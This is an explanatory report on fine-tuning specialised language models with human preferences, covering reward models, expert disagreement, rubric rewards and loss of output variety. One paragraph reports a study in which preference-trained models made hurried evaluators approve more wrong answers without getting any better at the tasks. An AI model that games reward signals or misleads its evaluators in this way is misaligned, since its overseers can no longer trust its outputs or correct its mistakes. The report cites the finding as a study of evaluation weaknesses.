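# Fine-tuning specialised language models on human preferences: reward models, policy optimisation and the loss of variety

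## Background: learning from human preferences, and what a domain-specific model is

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which answers are better. People, or sometimes other models, compare answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones and less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Organisations in law, medicine, software and advertising now use preference fine-tuning on models for their own work.

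The method is appealing because people can often recognise quality without being able to define it. A senior lawyer may know at once which of two draft clauses is better but struggle to write a rule that identifies it.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model at the end of an email gives "Best" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "regards" 0.9, the sign-off "Best regards" has a probability of 0.36. To produce text, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

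A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability it assigns to a huge body of existing writing. The result is good at continuing documents, which is often not what a user wants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training as an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but the further training had changed which continuation was likely.

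Researchers call the model under training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). The probabilities for each prompt add up to one, so training that makes some answers more likely has to make others less likely.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose an advertising agency asks a model for a slogan and only four slogans are possible. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify which slogan the model gave. If training raises one slogan to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. If the model always gives the same slogan, the entropy is zero.

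Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Preference training compares the policy with a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before that stage of training. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. For the slogan that rose from 25% to 70%, the logarithm (in base 2) is 1.49. For each slogan that fell to 10%, it is −1.32. The average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.64 bits.

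| Probabilities of the four slogans | Entropy | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% (the reference model) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In this table the two measures change together only because the reference model started with equal probabilities. If a policy began with 70% on the first slogan and ended with 70% on the second, with the rest at 10% each, the KL divergence would be 1.68 bits but the entropy would be unchanged, because the most likely slogan would be different but the output would be no less varied. Dropping three of four equally likely slogans gives a KL divergence of only 2 bits, while always giving an answer that the reference model produced one time in a million gives about 20 bits. A limit on KL divergence therefore does much more to prevent strange answers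 than to preserve the full range of ordinary ones.

### Three steps: the summarisation study of 2020

The classic method starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. People then compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

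OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt with the small model GPT-2, in which the models matched the labellers' preferences, but these were not the preferences the researchers had in mind. The company had asked labellers of summaries only to ensure accuracy. The labellers favoured sentences copied wholesale from the source, so the models learned to copy.

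A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with larger models and supervised the labelling much more closely. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They first fine-tuned models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate those summaries. Then they showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

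The labellers were about 80 contractors, whom OpenAI paid by the hour regardless of output, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The appendices to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describe the procedure. Labellers read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would have missed. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. On a subset of the comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

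For the reward model, the team copied the fine-tuned summariser and gave the copy a new output layer that produces a single number. They trained it to give the preferred summary in each pair the higher number. Reinforcement learning then ran for a million rounds. In each round, the policy summarised a post, the reward model scored the summary, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights.

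The team subtracted a KL penalty, weighted by β, from each score to limit how far the policy moved from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the policy near the kind of summary on which the reward model had trained, where its scores were meaningful. They also wanted to discourage the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", that is, giving much the same answer every time, so loss of variety was already a concern when the method had its first real success.

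People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter version reached about 70%, partly because labellers liked longer summaries and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. With length held constant, OpenAI estimated the figure at 65%. The models also did well on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise.

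The researchers generated every test summary at a temperature of zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token. They had found that this gave better summaries. The judges therefore saw only one summary per post from each model, so a model that had lost all variety would have scored just as well as one that had kept it.

### InstructGPT and what followed

In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from one task to nearly any request a customer might type. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model of up to 175 billion parameters, to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, labelled the data. The team used some 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.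 To get more preference pairs from each labeller's time, they asked for a ranking of four to nine answers instead of a single comparison. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

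InstructGPT got worse at some standard academic tests, which OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls an "alignment tax". The team reduced it by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the reinforcement learning. The model also hedged too much, sometimes giving several answers to a question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. If they were right, the reward model had learned to reward the outward signs of humility, and the policy then produced them too often.

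The InstructGPT team said that the model had mostly learned the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instructed them. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result did not depend on the tastes of the original 40. But both groups were general contractors from the same suppliers, so their agreement is weak evidence that a tax adviser or a radiologist would make the same choices.

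Recipes have since grown longer. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, as using about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. These rewards are scores from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one. Many developers also replaced the reward model and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. By 2026 several leading laboratories were training separate specialist models, sometimes nine or more, and merging their skills into one general model. Preference training is now one stage among several, and in Lambert's account it mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards do more to improve mathematics and code.

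### What makes a model domain-specific

In this report, a domain-specific model is one whose weights have been trained for a single field or organisation. The 2020 summariser already fit that definition, since it had one task and about two thirds of its posts came from relationship forums, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* calls "a fairly specific domain". InstructGPT then extended the method to general use, and organisations with specialised needs are now using it for domain-specific models again.

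Many products that look specialised use a general model, not a domain-specific one in this sense. A law firm, for example, can instruct a general model to act as a contracts lawyer and follow the house style. It can also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Both methods change the prompt, x, but leave π unchanged, so without the instructions and documents the firm has the same model as every other customer. Fine-tuning changes π itself, and the change is present whatever the prompt.

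Retrieval suits facts that change, such as last week's judgment, because new documents can make up for the stale or invented output that *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) describes. Fine-tuning is better when the answer must follow a particular structure, style or format, according to *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025), which compares it to a student who absorbs material over time. Fine-tuning can also draw on far more examples than fit in a prompt. Not all training for a specialised field involves preferences. *ADEPT* (2025), which studies continued text prediction on specialised material, lists that method alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many organisations will combine several of these approaches.

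InstructGPT gives a rough idea of how much training can add to good instructions. Labellers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so prompting alone delivered part of the gain. GPT-3 dates from 2020, however, and current general models follow instructions far better, so an organisation today should expect a smaller advantage from fine-tuning for anything it can ask for in a prompt. The case for training is stronger for preferences that its experts hold but cannot spell out.

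An organisation that fine-tunes a specialised model on human preferences needs to know whether a numerical score can capture what experts in the field prefer, and how much variety the model loses when its developers optimise that score. Capturing expert preferences may be difficult, since even OpenAI's researchers disagreed over a quarter of short summaries of Reddit posts. Loss of variety matters more in some trades than in others. A bank may want one standard wording for a disclosure, but an advertising agency that asks for twenty slogans needs them to differ. Most of the direct evidence on lost variety comes from general-purpose models, so its implications for specialised models have to be inferred.

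## Where preference data comes from in a specialised field

A preference pair records which of two answers to a prompt someone preferred, but not who that person was, how much they knew or why they chose it. Organisations in specialised fields have six main sources of these pairs, and the resulting files can look identical. Unless developers track where each pair came from, training gives a radiologist's considered choice the same weight as a customer's accidental click.

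| Source | Who judges | Cost | What it misses | Whose preferences it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd comparisons | Paid general workers | Low | Errors that take training to notice | The workers' and those of whoever wrote their instructions |
| Expert comparisons | Practitioners in the field | High | The reasons for each choice | Those of the few experts who took part |
| Expert edits | Practitioners revising drafts | Low, if the job needed the edit anyway | Better answers that look nothing like the draft | The editor's, the client's and the house style |
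| User behaviour | People using the product | Very low | Mistakes that users do not notice | Mostly those of the heaviest users |
| Business outcomes | Customers, courts or markets | Low to record, but often slow | Quality that did not affect the result | Those of whoever clicked, bought or ruled |
| LLM judge | A prompted language model | Very low | Whatever the model cannot assess | Those its developers trained into it, and the prompt writer's |

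### What each source measures

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes crowdsourcing as often the only feasible way to collect preferences on a large scale, but reserves medical and other safety-critical judgements for experts. Some of the crowd workers' judgements are noise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 165 crowd workers, three doctoral students and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less often than recent language models did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators have no opinion on the question and make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict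 on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Experts notice more, but their time is expensive. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, taking over an hour on average for each comparison (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Other tasks are quicker. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of legal drafts from practising lawyers, plus 1,539 scores against rubrics (written lists of criteria). They valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. Comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scores, so each comparison cost perhaps $10. At that price, the million or so preference pairs in the Tülu 3 recipe would cost about $10 million. An organisation therefore has to choose which material its experts judge. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues,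 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters directed its experts to material that its existing training data covered thinly.

Edits capture expert judgement from work that experts already do. When a partner at a law firm corrects a model's draft, the firm can save the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The pair shows which words the partner objected to. But the two texts are usually similar, so they provide little information about drafts with a different structure, and a partner in a hurry will fix errors but leave mediocre passages alone. The pair also looks much the same whether the partner corrected a legal error or changed punctuation to suit personal taste.

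User behaviour is an even cheaper source of preference data. When a programmer accepts one suggested line of code and dismisses another, the software can log both decisions. The coding tool Cursor trains on signals of this kind. Most of these decisions concern single answers to different prompts, so developers have to either match them into pairs or train on them individually. The decisions are also an imperfect measure of preference, because a programmer may accept a line in order to rewrite it, or dismiss a good one because it appeared at a bad moment. Lambert lists the effect of the user interface on preference data as an open question.

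Business outcomes, such as clicks on an advertisement or a win in court, can be used as preference data in place of people's opinions. Meta, for example, uses click data to train a model that writes advertisements. But outcomes also depend on many things besides the text. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, while a weak one may win because the law is clearly on its side. Outcomes are much more useful in advertising than in law because an advertiser can isolate the effect of the text by showing two versions to randomly chosen groups of people, whereas a law firm cannot file two briefs in the same case.

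LLM judges can come close to experts on average but still differ sharply from them on important criteria. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for patent drafts with those of one patent attorney. The overall correlation was 0.72, but it was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. Judges can also differ from each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians gave answers to one set of diagnostic cases an average score of 74%. Gemini gave the same average, but GPT-5 gave 59%. An organisation that switches judges may therefore unintentionally change the preferences it is training on.

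### How far experts agree with each other and with themselves

Expert judgement may change over time, though it is usually assumed to be a fixed target that a model can get closer to with more data. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with nine experts, three language-processing researchers and six people from the IT industry. They scored computer-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness, then scored some of the proposals again about three months later. In the second round, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 25% had fallen by a point and 37.5% had risen by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny, but it is plausible that experts' scores shift in this way.

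The same team asked the experts to write down their criteria, then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert with and without those criteria. For seven of the nine experts, the model matched fewer of the expert's scores when the criteria were added. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge was tacit, or that the experts were rationalising, since they wrote the criteria after scoring. A stronger model might have used the criteria better, but the result still supports collecting judgements as well as rules.

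Medicine has better evidence on how often experts agree with their own earlier judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Each physician said whether an AI answer met a stated criterion, such as seeking missing context. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Harsh or lenient physicians were not the main cause. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation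 was specific to particular combinations of answer, criterion and physician, and none of the available data could predict it well.

Percentage agreement can make raters look more reliable than they are. If 90% of answers are bad, two physicians who call everything bad will agree every time. Researchers therefore often report a coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on whether answers were correct in 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the model that wrote them, but the average kappa was only 0.61. Alpha was 0.21 for how difficult the questions were. Agreement thus depends heavily on what developers ask, and asking which answer is better is vaguer than asking whether an answer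 is correct.

Legal experts also grade inconsistently. *SoK*, a review of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Better instructions reduce the disagreement. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

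### Error, legitimate difference and what averaging does

Experts disagree for at least two reasons, which call for opposite treatment. One expert may have misread the answer or grown tired, in which case that expert's label is wrong. Or both may have understood the answer but hold different, defensible views of what makes work good.

An agreement rate does not distinguish between these. Suppose every GDPval comparison had one right answer, and experts disagreed only because each sometimes made mistakes, independently of the others. Two experts who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong. Setting p² + (1 − p)² equal to the observed 0.71 gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority vote among three experts would then be right about 92% of the time, so pooling their judgements would remove more than half the errors.

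Now suppose that no expert makes a mistake, but 18% belong to a school of thought that always prefers the other answer. Two experts chosen at random would again agree 71% of the time. A majority vote of three would again favour the more common answer in about 92% of cases, but it would now discard a reasonable minority view.

*JudgmentBench* shows how well averaging can work under favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal drafts at three intended levels of quality, so the correct order was known. Lawyers preferred the better draft in only about 67% of single comparisons, but pooling the comparisons for each task produced a ranking close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Rubric scores from the same pool of lawyers reached only 0.15. Nagl objects that these drafts were better or worse in every respect at once, whereas real answers tend to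 be better in some respects and worse in others. This matters for averaging as well, because legitimate disagreements are likely to arise over such trade-offs.

Grading on the Thai bar exam shows how badly averaging can work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners 15 answers to grade, along with the official grading rules and a model answer. On two of the three questions the examiners agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. On the third they disagreed more than chance would predict. The rules did not cover how to grade an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the statute. One examiner gave three such answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

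One of these answers received scores of 1, 7 and 8. The average is 5.3, which counts as "acceptable" reasoning under the exam rules. None of the examiners gave that verdict, since the strict one judged the reasoning unusable and the other two judged it good. Taking the majority verdict instead would discard the strict examiner's view.

LLM judges also tended to miss the strict minority reading. Of 26 models that graded the same answers, 22 scored in or near the range of the lenient majority, and none reproduced the strict reading. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges were likewise more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 items. Both samples are small, but an organisation that picks its judge by agreement with the average expert should expect to lose the minority view.

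Physicians can legitimately disagree about what to do. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Agreement between the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.24, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. When language models were asked the same question ten times, they mostly gave the same answer every time, even on the cases that split the physicians. Preference data from a single LLM judge could therefore look unanimous on questions that divide physicians.

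The HealthBench results appear to conflict with those of Chandak and colleagues. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases with genuine medical ambiguity, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The rate was 28.0% when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing. The results probably differ because the two studies asked for different things. Physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but Chandak and colleagues made them choose a side. A preference pair also forces a choice, so it will probably turn more legitimate differences into apparent disagreement than a checklist does.

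Organisations can distinguish the causes of disagreement, at some expense. They can show experts the same pair again some weeks later, since experts are unlikely to repeat a random slip but will repeat a settled view. They can add missing facts to the prompt and see whether the disagreement goes away. They can also ask experts to explain their choices, which in the Thai case would have revealed a gap in the rules.

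### Two lawyers and one label

Suppose a hospital is buying software for patient records and wants a clause that limits the supplier's liability. A model drafts two versions. Both cap ordinary claims at twice the annual fee, but Clause A leaves liability for data breaches unlimited, while Clause B caps it at £10 million.

The first lawyer prefers Clause A, because a leak of patient records could cost the hospital far more than £10 million. The second lawyer prefers Clause B, knowing that the supplier is a small company whose insurance stops at £10 million. The supplier could not pay more than that, and insisting that it promise more might delay the purchase by months.

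If only the first lawyer sees the pair, the dataset lists Clause A as chosen and Clause B as rejected, with no mention of the supplier's size or insurance. Training then pushes the policy towards unlimited liability for hospitals in general, and away from Clause B, which a competent lawyer had good reasons to recommend. If only the second lawyer had seen the pair, training would have pushed the policy the other way.

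Asking more lawyers helps only partly. If six out of ten prefer Clause A and the organisation records only the majority choice, the label is the same as if all ten had preferred it. Keeping all ten votes at least records that the choice was close. A compromise cap of £30 million might please nobody, since it could be too low for the first lawyer and still three times what the supplier's insurer would pay.

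Much of this disagreement would disappear if the prompt described the supplier. Some would probably remain, because lawyers differ in how much risk they think a client should accept. In that case both clauses are good answers, and a label that marks one as rejected is misleading even if the lawyer chose carefully.

### Are experts always better raters than lay people?

Experts have a clear advantage over lay raters when it takes training to notice what is wrong with an answer. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to people in distress. Some replies endorsed the user's reading of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly, which might entrench a harmful interpretation. Two clinically trained annotators both found such endorsement in 30 instances, but a majority of lay raters caught only 18 of them. The lay raters also found replies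 written like a friend's about as helpful as those written like a therapist's (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friendly replies contained more endorsement. Training a model on these lay preferences would therefore have done little to discourage endorsement.

Fluency makes such errors harder to catch. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) between how relevant an answer was to the question and whether it was correct. Someone who does not know the law has little besides relevance to judge by. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% of the time when it was right. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so these rates are not general, though many of the questions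 people bring to specialists are hard.

Training on such judgements can make a model's errors harder for evaluators to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three to ten minutes to check answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. After preference training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the first task and 18.3% on the second. The evaluators worked under time pressure, so an expert who rushes through a queue of comparisons may be misled too.

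Experts are also swayed by appearances. Nagl cites studies in which grades for legal work rose with its length, its legal jargon and even the legibility of the handwriting. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text when quality is equal, may affect both experts and lay raters. A narrower specialism does not guarantee better agreement either. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. In the emotional-support study, the two clinically trained annotators had a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement. LLM judges using the same written definitions agreed more closely with the annotators' average (0.63 and 0.65) than the annotators did with each other, partly because an average is less noisy than one person's scores.

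Sometimes lay people are the right people to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide. Expertise matters most for questions of fact. A cardiologist can judge better than a patient whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether the patient understood the explanation.

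These judgements can conflict. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated AI answers to medical questions. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they placed more trust in Gemini's answers when physicians rated those more accurate. These patterns are tentative because there were so few raters. Still, a hospital that asks either group "which answer is better?" will get one label that mixes safety with clarity. It could instead ask physicians about safety and patients about clarity.

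## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than any panel of experts could read, and each needs a score. A reward model provides these scores by generalising from pairs of answers that experts have compared. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items compared in pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

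The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score, r. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A should win 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%.

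For each preference pair, developers compute a loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Each pair influences training in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. Pairs that the model already gets right with confidence therefore have little effect, while a mislabelled pair can have a large one.

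Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt carry meaning. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all the probabilities and losses unchanged. The training pairs never compare answers to different prompts, so the data don't determine whether a liability clause that scores 3 is better than a privacy notice that scores 1. A law firm therefore couldn't rely on a rule such as sending every draft that scores below 2 to a partner, because the same score could mean different things for different kinds of document. Reinforcement learning can still use the scores, because it only requires them to show which answers to a given prompt are better than others.

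The difference between two scores reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other, not how much better it is. In the liability clause example, if six out of ten lawyers prefer Clause A, the scores that fit best differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the dataset records only the majority choice, no finite difference fits best, because the loss on that pair keeps falling as the scores move apart.

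The formula also puts all answers on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Comparisons made by experts who care about different qualities may not follow this pattern.

### Four kinds of reward

Instead of using a learned reward model to score an answer, developers can ask an LLM judge for an overall grade, have a judge check the answer against written criteria, or run an automatic check.

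| Kind of reward | What produces the score | What developers must supply | Professional work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A network trained on preference pairs | Many comparisons | Advertising copy, tone, house style |
| LLM judge | A prompted language model that grades the whole answer | A prompt | Routine drafting that general models already judge well |
| Rubric reward | A judge that checks each criterion, usually with weights | Criteria, ideally for each prompt | Medical advice, legal memos, research reports |
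| Verifiable reward | A program that runs a test or compares answers | Tests or correct answers | Code, calculations, extracting dates from contracts |

The choice between a learned reward model and a rubric depends mainly on whether experts can write down what they want. Written criteria are easier to inspect and correct, but they can omit tacit knowledge, as probably happened in the study of business proposals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) favours rubrics over single overall scores, but also cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria will completely miss some possible preference. That is a worst case, but advertising may come closer to it than medicine does.

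Many jobs need more than one kind of reward. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained medical models on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with verifiable rewards and 10,000 open-ended questions with rubric rewards. Verifiable rewards alone barely improved the open-ended answers, and rubric rewards alone helped less with the multiple-choice ones. Using both gave better open-ended answers than rubrics alone. A tax firm could use a program to check the amount due and a rubric to check the explanation.

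### Specialising a learned reward model

Because expert comparisons are expensive, an organisation can train its reward model on plentiful general pairs first and then on a small set of its own. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* with a model of 7 billion parameters. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. The manager's answer counted as the preferred one for business, the poet's for literature, and so on. A reward model trained only on these pairs picked the preferred answer 77.9% of the time on average. Training first on general pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness raised this to 83.1%.

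The specialised training made the reward model worse at predicting general preferences. Cheng and colleagues reduced this effect in two ways. Using more general pairs beforehand lowered accuracy on the specialised pairs by 0.9 points, while also training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered it by 0.2. But no human expert took part, and a model can tell a poet from a manager by style alone. The study therefore supports training on general pairs first, but gives little idea of how many in-house pairs a real profession would need.

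An organisation can also reduce the number of comparisons it needs by deciding in advance what the score should depend on. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) did this for summaries of product reviews in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Experts from an e-commerce platform helped choose seven features, such as covering everything the reviewers mentioned and inventing nothing. A language model rated each summary on these features, and a small neural network learned from 940 expert comparisons how to combine the ratings into one score. Three experts preferred the resulting summaries to those of the previous best system 68% of the time. Invented content had the most influence on the score, which matched what the people who made the comparisons had reported.

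Nath and colleagues used 21 times fewer pairs than the smallest public preference dataset, but they did not train an ordinary reward model for comparison, so it is unknown how much data their method saves. Rubric rewards have since made it common to score answers on a list of features, but developers often choose the weights by hand. In *MedUPS* (2026), for example, a judge rates diagnostic answers on correctness (weight 3), specificity (1), grounding in the case (2) and completeness (1). The researchers chose these weights in advance and did not test them. An organisation with several hundred expert comparisons could instead learn such weights using the method of Nath and colleagues.

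If a field has plenty of text but no preference pairs, it may be possible to train a reward model for it using pairs from another field. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a method for this called DIAL. It trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from the field that has them. At the same time, it trains a second component, the critic, to identify which field a text comes from, using the reward model's internal representation of the text. Training also adjusts the reward model to make this identification harder, so the model comes to represent both fields in similar ways and the scoring rule can carry over.

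DIAL produced modest gains with a model of 2 billion parameters. It raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring them from clean text to messy internet posts. With ten labelled examples and a large amount of unlabelled text, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When transferring from short arguments to full essays, it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

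None of these tests transferred preferences from one profession to another. Wu and Choudhury prove a limit on the method's error, but the proof assumes that the same standard of quality applies in both fields. A lay reader and a lawyer may judge the same contract by different standards, and making the two fields look alike to the model could erase distinctions the lawyer cares about. HuatuoGPT-3's developers took a simpler approach, adding 10,000 rubric tasks from a mix of fields to their medical ones, but they did not measure how much these helped.

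Developers can also add domain knowledge to a reward model by merging it with a specialised model, which requires almost no new pairs. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of a general reward model and a mathematics model, both built from Llama 2 7B, with 65% from the reward model and 35% from the mathematics model. Accuracy on pairs of mathematical answers rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, while accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell by about three points. When the merged model chose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the proportion correct rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. A similar merger with a coding model was better at judging pairs of code, but no better at choosing among 16 programs.

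Lin and colleagues tested merging only on mathematics and code, and did not use the merged models for reinforcement learning. Verifiable rewards have since become standard in both fields, so merging would probably be more useful now in law, finance or medicine.

### HealthBench: a rubric written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to evaluate medical answers, but it has also become a template for rubric rewards. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. The criteria came from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to expose weaknesses in models. Each criterion carries a weighted number of points, according to ashyadav's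 *OpenAI Healthbench* (2025), and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

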